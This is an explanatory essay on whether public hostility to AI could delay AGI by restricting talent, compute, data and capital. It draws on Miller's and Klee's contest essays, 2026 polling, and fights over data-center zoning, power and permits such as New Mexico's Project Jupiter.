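# Could an anti-AI backlash slow AGI development through choke points in talent, compute, data and capital?

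## Why might hostility to AI delay AGI?

An anti-AI backlash is public hostility to artificial intelligence that people act on by voting, legislating, protesting, boycotting, refusing to work in the field or shunning those who do. A few writers have argued that such a backlash could delay artificial general intelligence (AGI) by decades, because the companies trying to build it depend on people, machines and money that a hostile society can withhold. Geoffrey Miller, a psychologist at the University of New Mexico, made this argument at length in May 2023, when the backlash was still mostly posts on social media.

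AGI here means AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled people, but definitions differ. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Open Philanthropy (2023), the grant-maker whose essay contest Miller entered, defined AGI as AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, another entry in the contest, stressed that this is a high bar, since even a superhuman system would not meet it if it cost too much to run. Under the contest's definition, a backlash that makes computing more expensive can delay AGI without stopping any research.

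Frontier AI means the most capable models at a given time and the few companies that build them. If anyone builds AGI, it will presumably be one of those companies, so hostility to AI would delay AGI only if it affected them.

### What a new model needs

A developer needs compute, data, researchers and capital. Compute is the computing power used to train, test and run models. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) describes compute as a frontier lab's main input and includes in it the specialized chips, the data centers that house them and the electricity that powers them.

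The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the stages at which a developer uses compute. In pre-training, tens or hundreds of thousands of chips run for weeks or months over billions or trillions of examples to produce a base model with broad knowledge but few refined skills. Post-training then shapes that model with worked examples or rewards for good outputs, and takes less compute but a lot of human labor. The finished model needs compute whenever anyone uses it, and much of the recent gain in capability has come from letting models work longer on each problem. Research experiments and safety tests use the same stock of chips, so a lab short of compute must choose between serving its customers and developing its next model.

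Data are the examples the model learns from. Most come from the internet, and people have to clean, filter and label them, though developers increasingly use synthetic data generated by other programs. Researchers design the training methods and the experiments that improve them. Their work produces algorithmic progress, which means more capability from the same compute. Few people do this work. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, puts the total headcount of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, at about 5,300 in September 2026, and far from all of them do research.

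Capital pays for talent, data and compute, but most of it goes to compute. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion in 2025, including $4.1 billion on compute for research and training and $2.7 billion on compute for customers. Together, these made up 70% of the total. At the Chinese developer Z.ai, compute's share was about 62% in the first half of that year, and staff accounted for 23%. Companies rent much of this capacity under contracts signed years ahead. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reported that Anthropic had $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. But even a well-funded company cannot buy a building permit that a county refuses to issue, or hire a researcher who will not take the job at any salary.

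### Miller's argument

Open Philanthropy offered $225,000 in prizes for essays that might change its staff's minds about AI. One of the two contest questions asked for the probability that someone develops AGI by January 1, 2043, and the judges' answers ranged from about 10% to 45%. The contest drew 135 submissions, according to Schukraft's *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*.

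Miller's essay begins by separating two influences on when AGI arrives, the difficulty of the technical problem and the resources that go into solving it. Most forecasters, Miller says, argue about the difficulty and assume that the resources will keep growing. This is a fair description of much of the forecasting of the time. *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* (Beckstead, leopold and colleagues, 2022), which launched a predecessor of the contest, put the chance of AGI by 2043 at 20%. In explaining that figure, Beckstead did allow for some slowdown in the growth of inputs, but gave technical reasons for a late arrival, such as insufficient hardware or data, and did not list public opposition among them.

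Miller's essay describes three kinds of event that could set off the backlash. The first is unemployment, which might reach lawyers, accountants and programmers before manual workers. These professionals are educated and politically engaged, and once out of work they would have time to organize; Miller expected this within 5 to 20 years. The second is sexual uses of AI, including deepfake pornography, chatbots that imitate a neighbor or a former lover, and sex robots in forms that would disgust almost everyone. The third is violence, such as attacks with hacked self-driving cars or assassinations by drone, which might make the public notice that AI lets people kill from a distance. Miller thought two centuries of fiction, starting with *Frankenstein*, had already primed people to fear AI.

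The backlash would then work through four choke points, which are hard-to-replace resources that AI development needs and that hostile people can restrict.

- Talent. If the public came to see AI research as evil, researchers would lose friends, partners and landlords, and most could move to equally well-paid work in cybersecurity or gaming. Miller contrasts them with scholars of intelligence or behavior genetics, who have lived with stigma for decades and chose their fields knowing it. AI researchers are used to admiration and have no such defenses.
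- Funding. Many investors already avoid tobacco, weapons and gambling, and could add AI to the list. Since disgust spreads by contact, a large company that owned a stigmatized AI lab would see its own shares fall until it sold the lab or shut it.
- Suppliers. Chipmakers, cloud companies, banks, law firms and even caterers might drop AI companies to protect their own names.
- Laws. Stigma prepares the way for bans, as Miller says it did with chemical weapons and human cloning, and bans decay when stigma fades, as with cannabis.

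Miller expects informal stigma to delay AI research more than formal law would. Regulation alone might delay it only weakly, because determined people evade it. If nearly everyone thought the work was evil, colleagues and relatives would monitor researchers, prosecutors would find existing statutes to apply, and an agreement between the United States and China would become possible. Miller calls the chance of a sufficiently strong backlash "fairly high" but gives no number, which is a weakness in an entry to a forecasting contest.

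The four choke points cover the inputs to a model unevenly. Miller lists data as a resource but describes no way to cut it off, and covers compute only through suppliers who are ashamed of their customers. Miller did not foresee local fights over data centers, in which residents object to the electricity, water and land that the centers use. Residents can oppose a data center without feeling moral horror at AI, even if they use a chatbot every day. By October 2026 these fights were serious enough for Anthropic to warn investors about them, according to Raimonde's *Anthropic IPO filing warns of power, water and climate-related risks*. Anthropic also warned that some investors might refuse to buy shares on environmental or social grounds, which is close to Miller's funding scenario. Its share sale the following month still reached a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares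 jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

### Klee's nuclear analogy

Some months before Miller, Trevor Klee made a related case in an entry for the Future Fund's contest, which proposed lowering the estimated chance of AGI by 2043 from 20% to 2%. Klee's precedent was Three Mile Island, the nuclear plant that had a partial meltdown in March 1979. Nobody died, and no clear rise in cancer followed, but by Klee's account US regulators authorized no new reactor construction between 1979 and 2012, while electricity sales roughly doubled. How much public hostility contributed to that stall is disputed. The nuclear industry's executives had thought their obstacles were technical, and Klee thought AI forecasters were making the same mistake.

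In Klee's version, the trigger is an accident with an "intermediate" AI, one more capable than the systems of 2022 but well short of AGI. A school security system might not lift a lockdown during a shooting, or a drug cartel might use AI to design new forms of methamphetamine. Each episode leads to rules that make development slower and more expensive, until a new model takes as much effort to approve as a new drug or, after an especially frightening accident, a nuclear plant. Alternatively, the armed forces take over the technology, which then advances at the pace of a fighter jet program. Klee expected China to follow, more because its government suppresses anything that might threaten its control than because of protest.

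The 2% deserves little weight as an estimate, because the contest offered its largest prize to anyone who could move the organizers below 3%, and Klee said openly that such exact probabilities made no sense to him. His essay does add a mechanism, which relies on regulators. Miller preferred a different one and thought that regulators alone would achieve little.

### Objections and replies

One reader who commented on Miller's essay thought the profits from AI were too large for any backlash to overcome, particularly as computing gets cheaper every year. The nearest precedent this reader could think of was human cloning, but the reader saw important differences. Cloning had uncertain gains and used specialized techniques, while the whole economy needs computers and nobody can say exactly where "doing AI" begins. Miller replied that the belief in AGI's immense benefit was speculative and almost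 religious, that other stigmatized fields had also promised a great deal, and that a stigmatized technology loses its reputation for usefulness as well as decency.

That reply was stronger in 2023 than it is now. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, about 14 times as much as a year earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026). Customers who pay that much have judged the product's value for themselves. Miller's examples are also a poor match, because behavior genetics and intelligence research depend on grants, journals and university posts, all of which academics can deny to one another, while a company with paying customers needs none of them.

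The same reader doubted that sexual uses of AI would trigger a backlash. On that reasoning, the reader argued, governments should already have banned the internet and video games, yet both have met some stigma but nothing close to a ban. Miller's reply addressed the profits but not this point. The objection has some force, since these cases suggest that people can find a use of a technology repulsive and still keep the technology.

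Another objection was that at least one state would decide it needed AGI for national security. Miller conceded that this might happen, but thought the United States was then the only significant developer, so American companies could end the race by stopping. Few people would now describe the United States as the only significant developer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes the Chinese systems DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi among its examples of leading language systems.

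The strongest objection came from a largely sympathetic reader, who believed that moral concerns were already keeping some talented people out of AI companies and expected much more outrage, but predicted that it would do little to slow frontier AI. The likely triggers are abuses of narrow AI (systems that do one kind of task), and laws against deepfakes or armed drones can pass without affecting the training of frontier models. Slowing that training would take drastic, well-targeted measures coordinated across countries, which anger seldom produces. Miller agreed with much of this and called the power of a backlash to slow AI "the Big Question", on which his own confidence was low. He added that a few million committed activists would be enough to outnumber the industry.

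A commenter who sided with Miller worried that people may not revolt until they see that AI is about to take their jobs, and that by then it may be too late to stop it.

Miller took no position in 2023 on whether a backlash would be good. The later *We need to morally stigmatize anyone associated with building AGI/ASI* calls for starting one (ASI is artificial superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability). A reader objected that Miller addressed conservatives and presented AI as a liberal project, which might lead liberals to support AI for that reason. Stigma as strong as Miller describes needs most of society to share it, which a partisan quarrel would prevent.

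### What the argument needs

For hostility to delay AGI, four conditions have to hold together.

1. Hostility becomes action. Polls that show dislike of AI slow nothing until people vote on it, pass laws, withhold money or turn down jobs.
2. The action reaches a resource that frontier developers use. A ban on AI companions for children may be popular and wise and still leave every training run on schedule.
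3. The developers cannot replace the resource. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats this as a question of how far inputs complement one another. If AI models can do much of a researcher's work, then the loss of researchers matters less. If progress depends on large experiments, no number of tireless AI researchers will make up for missing chips. Cheap imitation is a limited escape: a developer can train a small model on a stronger one's outputs, but somebody has to build the stronger one first.
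4. The restriction lasts, and it holds wherever companies build frontier AI. A one-year halt in one state may only move a data center across the border.

If the four conditions were independent and each had an even chance of holding, the chance of all four holding would be one in sixteen, but they are probably not independent. Miller prefers stigma to law, which amounts to a bet that stigma alone could satisfy all four, because people who think the work is evil will act against everyone who supplies it, including those in other countries. Klee's regulators would have to achieve the same result one rule and one country at a time.

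## How hostile is the public to AI?

Most American voters think AI will do society more harm than good, and most Americans would oppose a data center near their homes. Yet hardly any call AI the country's most important problem, and many use it regularly. Polls tend not to separate how much people dislike AI from how important they think it is and what they will do about it.

### Concern about AI in general

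Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that 52% of 3,488 adults surveyed in June were more concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life. Another 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% felt both equally. The concerned share was 37% when Pew began asking in 2021. Almost all of the rise came between 2022 and 2023, and the share has stayed between 50% and 52% since then. Among adults under 30, however, it rose from 39% in 2024 to 55% in 2026.

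Other questions produce similar majorities. ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos found in October that 57% of Americans thought AI was bad for society, though 50% thought it was good for them personally (The Pulse of NH, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*). In the AP Voter Poll of more than 100,000 midterm voters, about six in ten said AI would do more to hurt society than help it (Boston 25 News, *Republicans were punished in the midterms for Trump's economic policies*, 2026).

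Many people also want AI to slow down. A late-September poll of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a research center run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC, found that 64% said AI technology in the United States was developing too quickly and 8% said too slowly (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Fox News asked registered voters in December 2025 to choose between careful development and rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China, and eight in ten chose careful development (*Voters say go slow on AI development*).

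CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes a September survey of 2,051 adults in which most wanted AI to slow down but very few wanted to stop it completely. Most also thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China. These views conflict unless China slows down too, so a politician could cite the survey to support either slowing AI or racing China.

Americans may be unusually worried. Faverio and Kikuchi (2026), in *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence*, report that concern is lower in many of the 24 other countries where Pew asked. Those countries don't include China, which matters most to arguments about an AI race. There is also hostility outside the United States. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, list protests in India, Britain and France, and an attack in Amsterdam in which activists threw acid-filled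 balloons at a data center under construction.

### Opposition to data centers

Pollsters find the largest majorities against AI when they ask about local data centers. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports that in March 2026, 71% of Americans opposed building an AI data center in their area, including 48% who were strongly opposed. In the same survey, 53% opposed a local nuclear power plant when asked a question with parallel wording. Opposition to nuclear plants in Gallup's polls has not exceeded 63% since 2001.

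Two other pollsters have asked about local data centers more than once. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania reports its summer survey of 1,320 citizens in *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026). Black Engineer's *Local Data Centers Face Opposition, New Surveys Show* (2026) gives results over a year from Heatmap Pro, which surveys people by text message.

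| Pollster | When | Oppose | Strongly oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap Pro | August 2025 | 42% | 24% |
| Heatmap Pro | February 2026 | 51% | 37% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | February–March 2026 | 49% | not given |
| Gallup | March 2026 | 71% | 48% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | June–July 2026 | 61% | 44% |
| Heatmap Pro | August 2026 | 75% | 61% |

In late winter, polls of opposition to data centers differed by about 20 points, probably because they offered different answers. Annenberg let people say that they neither supported nor opposed a data center, Heatmap let them say they were unsure, and between a fifth and a third of respondents chose those options. Gallup recorded almost nobody without a view, so some of the 71% it counted as opposed presumably had no firm opinion. By summer the choice of answers mattered less, since more than 60% were opposed even when they could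 decline to take a side. Wording also doesn't easily explain the trend, because both Annenberg and Heatmap found a steep rise in opposition. In Heatmap's surveys, the share who somewhat supported data centers fell from 30% to 11% in a year.

### Importance, votes and use

When pollsters ask for the single most important issue, almost nobody chooses AI. In June, Echelon Insights (2026) gave voters a list of 16 issues; 1% picked AI first and 29% picked the cost of living. Navigator Research's *Congressional Battleground Issues Survey* (2026) asked 1,500 likely voters in competitive districts what Congress should make its top priority, and 1% chose AI. In July, Pew Research Center (2026) asked registered voters to name in their own words the issue they most wanted candidates to discuss, and fewer than 4% named AI. Mills (2026) reported in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*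 that after the election Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, ranked AI last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1%.

AI influenced many voters in the 2026 midterms but decided the vote of very few, though exit polls seem to show otherwise. NBC News found that 56% of voters called data centers and AI a "crucial or major factor" in their vote, according to Truthout's *The GOP Wasn't the Only Midterms Loser* (2026). CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also reports that over half called data centers a major factor. But a voter can rate a dozen things as major and still choose only one as the most important. In the AP Voter Poll, which used a similar scale, about nine in ten voters called the cost of living crucial or major. About half called high prices crucial, but only about a quarter said the same of AI.

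An issue that voters rank low can still produce laws if opinion on it is lopsided, because politicians who act on it, for example by restricting data centers, annoy few people. Buchanan's respondents named AI companies and data centers among the industries they wanted Democrats to crack down on, alongside health insurers and drug companies. Ranking hardly matters on a local ballot measure, because voters decide the issue separately from concerns such as grocery prices. Opponents of development won 40 of 41 such contests in November.

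Dislike of AI has done much less to change what people use. More than a billion people worldwide use AI. According to Fox News, 48% of US registered voters used it at least monthly in December 2025, up six points in half a year, even though the share who were extremely or very worried about it had risen seven points in two years, to 63%. People who use AI are less negative about it. In the Annenberg survey, 29% of heavy users expected it to harm the country, compared with 54% of people who had not used it in the past month. But heavy users were almost as likely as nonusers to oppose a local data center (60% compared with 64%). A developer can therefore have trouble finding sites for data centers even if it keeps its customers.

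### What people object to

Of the worries about AI that might grow into a mass movement, job loss is the most widespread. In Pew Research Center's June survey, 71% expected AI to mean fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) quotes a truck driver in rural Minnesota who imagined self-driving trucks running on the interstate around the clock. So far this is mostly fear of the future, since US unemployment was 4.2% at the midterms. Job losses would not directly restrict any resource developers need, but they could lead to limits on the use of AI at work, which would cut revenue and make capital harder to raise.

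Complaints about electricity and water bear directly on compute. When Gallup asked opponents of local data centers for their reasons in April, half mentioned the use of resources, including 18% each for water and energy. About a fifth mentioned effects on local life, such as traffic and crowding, and a similar share mentioned costs, such as higher utility bills. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (Talking Points Memo, 2026) reports an August survey of 1,000 adults in which 28% cited the environment as a reason and 13% cited a broad distrust of AI and its makers. Most of this opposition would apply equally to any factory that used as much water and made as much noise, so a developer might reduce it by paying for its own power or using less water.

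Koyama, Chen and Saxena (2026), in *The Infrastructure Divide*, used a language model to sort 798 Reddit posts about data centers and grouped the arguments against data centers. Resource use made up 43% of those arguments, and complaints about secrecy and the choice of sites made up 34%. Posts against data centers outnumbered posts in favor by 2.6 to 1 and drew 8.5 times as many comments. The ratio deserves some caution because the labeling rules counted a news report of a rejected data center as a post against data centers, and Reddit users are not a representative sample of the public.

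Artists and writers object that developers train models on their work without permission or payment. This objection could affect the supply of training data even without majority support, because a few copyright holders can sue. Privacy concerns could also affect the supply of data. In the Annenberg survey, 69% expected AI to harm privacy and data security and 6% expected it to help, the worst result among 13 areas. Children's online safety had the second-worst result, but rules to protect children need not restrict any of the resources used in training.

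Fear of losing control over AI is the grievance that most directly concerns frontier training. About eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control. In the ABC poll, a third saw a high risk of human extinction. People who act on this fear would presumably want national limits on compute or training, and they might think worse of researchers who continue the work. But they have no local venue, such as a county hearing, where they can object to superintelligence.

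Of the triggers that Miller predicted, unemployment matches the polls best, although people began to fear layoffs before they happened. Violence matches partly, since 73% of respondents in the ABC poll saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, and CBS found that most people worried about others using AI to do harm. Disgust at sexual uses of AI hardly appears in the polls, though it may be behind some of the concern for children. Water use and electricity bills have prompted more action than any of these triggers.

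### What turns opinion into pressure

People are more likely to keep up pressure when they have a local target, groups to join, allies in both parties and an event that provokes them. The best evidence on the local target comes from the two Annenberg surveys. Between early spring and July, opposition to local data centers rose by 12 points, but the shares of people who expected AI to harm the country and who thought the government had regulated it too little did not change significantly.

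Having a particular project to oppose also makes organizing easier. Thousands of residents have testified against such projects at municipal hearings, and they know what winning would mean. The wider anti-AI movement has no equally clear goal. Luccioni and LaCroix describe protest posters that show killer robots, surveillance cameras and figures for the water that chatbots consume. A law can define a training run by its computing power, so Luccioni and LaCroix go too far in arguing that policy aimed at "AI" will fail because the word covers more than one kind of technology. But protesters who want different things will find it hard to agree on such a law.

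Opposition to data centers is common in both parties but stronger among Democrats. In the summer Annenberg survey, 69% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans opposed local data centers. Republicans are also less worried about AI itself, and 51% of them called it good for society in the ABC poll. In a survey reported in Talking Points Memo, opponents of data centers were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after controlling for party, ideology and demographics. Because that survey was conducted only once, it cannot show whether data centers changed people's votes or whether people who disliked President Trump turned against data centers because he promotes them. If the second explanation is right, some Republicans may come to defend data centers out of loyalty to him. For now, neither party has a clear advantage on the issue, and 39% of adults trust neither to handle AI well.

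Unlike the backlash in Klee's nuclear analogy, the present hostility was not set off by a single accident. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in 2026, told a Newsweek panel that voters were not angry about any one thing AI had done and felt that the world was slipping out of their control. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, told the same panel that AI executives' own warnings about job losses and other risks had added to the anxiety. Nobody knows how much hostility a serious accident would add, and none of these polls can show it, because pollsters recorded people's opinions without testing what changes them.

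### Could the mood fade?

Public hostility to AI could plausibly fade. Many people oppose data centers they have never seen. Only 8% of Americans know that they live near one, and another 15% think they might, according to Fortune (2026). Opinions moved 12 points in four months and could move back, and opposition to nuclear plants has fallen ten points from its peak in Gallup's surveys. People also see benefits in AI. In the Annenberg survey, 57% expected it to help medical research and 16% expected it to harm that research.

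The argument that public hostility will harden rests on how strongly people feel and how young many opponents are. In Heatmap's surveys, the share of people strongly opposed rose from 24% to 61% in a year, and people with strong views are more likely to attend a hearing. Opposition to local data centers is highest among adults under 30, at 70%, although younger people usually adopt new technology sooner than older people. These adults will be voting for decades. Familiarity with AI doesn't seem to reduce hostility either, since many heavy users object.

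The evidence that public opinion is hardening is weak for AI in general but stronger for data centers, since several pollsters using different methods have found that opposition to them has grown. Overall concern about AI has barely changed since 2023, even though the models have improved enormously, and it may not rise much further without actual job losses or an accident.

Luccioni and LaCroix treat much of the public hostility to AI as a moral panic, meaning public outrage far greater than the harm that provokes it. The label fits fears of killer robots better than complaints about a water supply. They also point out, following the sociologist Stanley Cohen, that official responses to a panic often outlast it. A permanent zoning ban, for example, stays in force until officials repeal it, whereas a moratorium, which is a temporary halt to permits or construction, lapses unless they renew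 it.

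## How do opponents stop data centers?

Residents who oppose a data center can seldom stop it themselves and have to persuade someone who can, usually an official whose approval the developer needs. A large project depends on a city or county, a utility and several state agencies, so a developer who has won over one of them can still wait years for another.

| What the developer needs | Who can refuse it | How long a refusal can last |
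|---|---|---|
| Zoning | City council or county commission, and in some places voters | Months or years for a moratorium, indefinitely for a denial or ban |
| Grid connection | Utility or grid operator, under rules set by state regulators | Until the grid has room, which can take years |
| Air permit for on-site gas power | State environment agency | Until the developer submits an acceptable design |
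| Water | State water officials and the local water utility | Until the developer finds another supply |
| Tax exemption | State legislature, county or city | Indefinitely, though the developer may build anyway |

### The approvals

Opponents can first fight a data center's zoning, and they may be able to overturn a rezoning that officials have approved. In April 2026, commissioners in Coweta County, Georgia, voted three to two to rezone about 829 acres of rural land for Project Sail, a $17 billion data center. Opponents needed 10,971 signatures to force a public vote, and the election office accepted 11,065. On January 12, 2027, voters will decide whether to repeal the rezoning and ban data centers everywhere in the county, according to UA.News' *Georgia schedules vote on $17 billion data center*.

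Utilities seldom refuse a grid connection outright, but the wait is often so long that developers build their own power plants. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) cites a count of 12 projects that would rely mainly on on-site power. Their combined announced capacity is 10.6 gigawatts (GW), about the output of ten large nuclear reactors. Developers who generate power on site avoid the grid queue, but they need an air permit and usually a gas pipeline, which gives more officials a chance to refuse approval.

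Water shortages can stop a project. Independence County, Arkansas, cited its limited water supply when it adopted a moratorium on data centers that runs through 2031, although no developer had proposed one there.

Refusing a tax exemption makes a data center more expensive without prohibiting it. States can exempt data center equipment from sales tax, and local governments can reduce property taxes. SpaceX, which now owns the AI developer xAI, has asked the city of Starbase, Texas, to reduce property taxes on a $24 billion power plant and computing complex. The city commission will consider the request on December 9, according to CNA's *SpaceX plans $24 billion gas power plant, data center project in Texas*.

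Building on federal land avoids some local officials but makes the project subject to federal environmental law. Near Boulder City, Nevada, a federal administrative court suspended the approval of a large data center on public land. *Judge halts data center construction on public land* (Solis, 2026) reports that the court thought the government had probably erred by approving construction without a proper environmental analysis.

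### Project Jupiter

Project Jupiter, in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, is one of the largest data center campuses under construction in the United States. Oracle would lease it for 18 years, and OpenAI would use it. The plans call for up to 2.45 GW of generating capacity on site, according to *Stargate Project Jupiter*, a profile by Cleanview, a firm that tracks data centers and power plants.

The developers won over the county quickly. Its commissioners approved $165 billion in industrial revenue bonds in September 2025, and construction began the same month. In New Mexico these bonds work mainly as a tax break, because the county nominally owns whatever they finance. Opponents sued over the vote, but their suits have not stopped construction. KRWG's *Report critical of Project Jupiter back online after attorney’s legal threats* (2026) describes one suit that accuses the commissioners of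 violating the state's open meetings law.

Electricity has been much harder to secure. The developers first planned to burn natural gas in turbines on site. A gas plant of this kind needs a stricter federal permit, which takes longer to review, if it can emit 250 tons or more of a pollutant in a year. Acoma, a company set up for the project, applied for two permits instead of one. It proposed to cap nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog, at 248.90 tons a year from an East plant and 249.97 tons from a West plant. Each cap is just under the threshold, but together they would allow almost 499 tons.

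Within weeks, the New Mexico Environment Department (2025) objected in its *Incomplete Determination of Air Quality Permit Application No. 10732* that a cap 1.1 tons below the threshold was not enforceable in practice. The East plant could emit up to 521 tons a year without a cap. The department told Acoma to propose a lower limit or apply for the stricter permit. State rules allow 90 days for a decision on the easier permit and 180 days for the stricter one, counted from the day the department declares the application complete. The rules also forbid the developer to start building the plant before it has the permit. Maleena Light, a member of the public, argued in a comment on the applications that the developers had split one power project in two to avoid the stricter review.

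The department declared both applications complete in January 2026, making a decision due by April 22. In March, it postponed the decision to July 21 and ordered a public hearing, citing more than 7,000 public comments, according to News From The States. The number of comments may not be a good measure of local opinion. Kiowa County Press' *New Mexico Project Jupiter data center developers announce new plans* mentions an anonymous out-of-state group that was active during the review, and *New Mexico Environment Department to hold hearing for Project Jupiter data center* (Bowling, 2026) reports complaints involving residents' names. But the comments still gave officials a reason to hold a hearing, which added time to the review.

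On April 27 the developers withdrew both applications and replaced the turbines with fuel cells from Bloom Energy, which make electricity from gas without burning it. Oracle expected this to cut nitrogen oxide emissions by about 92%. The developers had to file a new application for the new design, and the review started again.

Fuel cells still need gas, and the site has no pipeline. Stephanie Garcia Richard, who runs New Mexico's State Land Office, refused in March to let a 17-mile pipeline cross state land. In July she refused again and called the burden on the state's water and other natural resources "extreme" (Bowling 2026, *New Mexico land commissioner blocks Project Jupiter-related pipeline*). The pipeline company had also asked federal regulators for fast approval. The regulators' staff protested in April because the state's historic preservation office had not signed off, and in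 May the regulators began a full review that required the company to study routes avoiding state land. The company replied that no such route was workable.

The dispute over the air permit then shifted to the hearing date. In late July the hearing officer refused to move it up from October, then did so two days later. Environmental groups asked for his removal, and he stepped aside in August. The state supreme court paused the proceedings on August 23, then rejected the challenges and let them resume in September. In October, newly released emails showed that updated modeling had doubled the expected concentrations of pollutants, according to KRWG's *Oracle touts Project Jupiter benefits during tour as wrangling over power continues* (2026). Oracle revised the design again and promised to reduce greenhouse gas emissions from 8.8 million to 5.7 million tons a year, but the changes gave the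 department more to review.

The developers had wanted a quick hearing. Their lawyer said in the summer that delay would cost them $325 million a month from November, according to KANW's *Hearing for Project Jupiter data center’s air quality permit application rescheduled* (2026). But on November 3 they joined the department in asking to cancel a hearing set for December 7, because the department needed more time to study the revisions. Deb Haaland, who won the governor's race that day, plans to pause large data center projects on her first day in office. She will also choose the head of the agency that decides on the permit, according to KRWG's *State, developers ask to delay public hearing on Project Jupiter* (2026).

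By October the first buildings were nearly finished but had no power. Oracle now wants a connection to the local utility, El Paso Electric, for the last stage of construction, testing and emergencies. To win support, it has offered the county another $600 million in benefits, including credits on local electricity bills. A resident at a press conference replied that the community was not for sale. Commissioners are due to vote on December 8, according to KRWG's *Oracle presents new Project Jupiter Community Benefits Agreement* (2026).

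Estimates of the delay vary. In June Oracle told investors to expect delivery in the first half of 2027. That month the research firm SemiAnalysis moved its estimate of first power to 2029 because it did not expect the pipeline in time (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, 2026). But in August the pipeline company pushed its own date back by only six months, to February 2027, and Oracle insisted that the project was on schedule (KANW, *Proposed gas pipeline for Project Jupiter data center delayed to 2027*, 2026). In September Oracle told its developer that it wanted to defer payments if the campus missed a planned 2028 launch, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Asianet Newsable (*ORCL Stock Slides To Early August Levels*). A slip to 2029 is plausible, but it is one firm's forecast, and a larger grid connection or quick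 approval of the pipeline could shorten the delay.

The opponents caused only part of this delay. Regulators questioned the emission caps before most of the public had commented, and the developers chose a design that barely met the rules and then changed it twice. But each change gave opponents another filing to challenge, and even failed challenges took weeks. Knuhtsen and colleagues conclude that local opposition rarely stops a well-funded project of this size, but often adds months to its permitting and hearings.

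### Counting blocked projects

Most of the fights are over smaller projects, and no official agency counts them. The figures in the news come mainly from two private trackers. Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs, counts projects that local opposition has blocked or delayed. Relae counts cancellations that follow community pushback.

| Tracker | Period in 2026 | What it counts | Projects | Planned investment |
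|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | January–March | Blocked or delayed | 75 | $130 billion |
| Data Center Watch | April–June | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| Relae | July–September | Canceled | 16 | $64 billion |

The table's figures of 75 and 16 projects aren't comparable, because Data Center Watch includes projects that may still go ahead and Relae leaves them out. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports that Relae counted only seven cancellations in the third quarter of 2025, so Relae's own count has risen since then. The drop between the first two quarters of 2026 is harder to interpret. *Q1 2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) describes the first quarter as the worst on record for developers, about equal to the whole of 2025, so some decline afterward would not be surprising.

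The dollar figures record what developers planned to spend, and they may still spend all of it on projects that were only delayed. The canceled projects Relae counted were worth $4 billion each on average, more than twice the average in Data Center Watch's figures, so a few very large projects may account for much of Relae's total. Many projects in such counts were speculative and might have failed even without opposition.

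Counties and cities stopped 11 of the 16 projects, using ordinary powers over land use. According to Relae, they formally denied seven and ended four more with zoning bans, while developers withdrew the other five. The withdrawals are weaker evidence of the opponents' strength, because a developer might also leave for financial reasons.

Opposition has become easier to organize. Data Center Watch found that the number of active groups more than doubled in the first three months of 2026 and that they now operate in 49 states. State legislators filed over 300 bills about data centers in the first six weeks of the year. They proposed statewide moratoriums in 14 states, with proposals coming from both parties.

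### From counties to states

Some local governments now act before a developer arrives. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) lists examples from the summer. Harpersville, Alabama, adopted a six-month moratorium after developers approached neighboring towns. Superior, Wisconsin, adopted a one-year moratorium when Google proposed a data center across the state line in Minnesota. Santa Fe County, New Mexico, halted new construction for 18 months while it writes rules.

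A moratorium blocks very little where no developer has chosen to build. Knuhtsen and colleagues looked at four Indiana counties that had adopted one and found no data centers in any of them, only early proposals. They say the same of Maine, where the legislature passed the country's first statewide ban and the governor vetoed it in April. Developers had planned less than 5 megawatts there, about 1/500 of Project Jupiter's capacity. But early restrictions can steer developers away from places they might have chosen later, and none of the counts of blocked projects would include those cases.

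New York was the first state to impose a moratorium on new data centers. On July 14 Governor Kathy Hochul ordered a one-year halt on those of 50 megawatts or more. The threshold exempts small facilities, such as those many businesses use, but covers any large enough to matter for frontier AI.

Texas followed in August under a Republican governor, Greg Abbott. He paused new grid connections for data centers, ordered an audit of proposed projects and, in September, widened the pause to state permits. None of this required a new law. Developers have announced 88.4 GW of data centers in Texas that they have not started to build, more than in any other state with a pause promised or in force. Just after the November election, Cleanview thought the result would probably extend the pause.

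### The November 2026 elections

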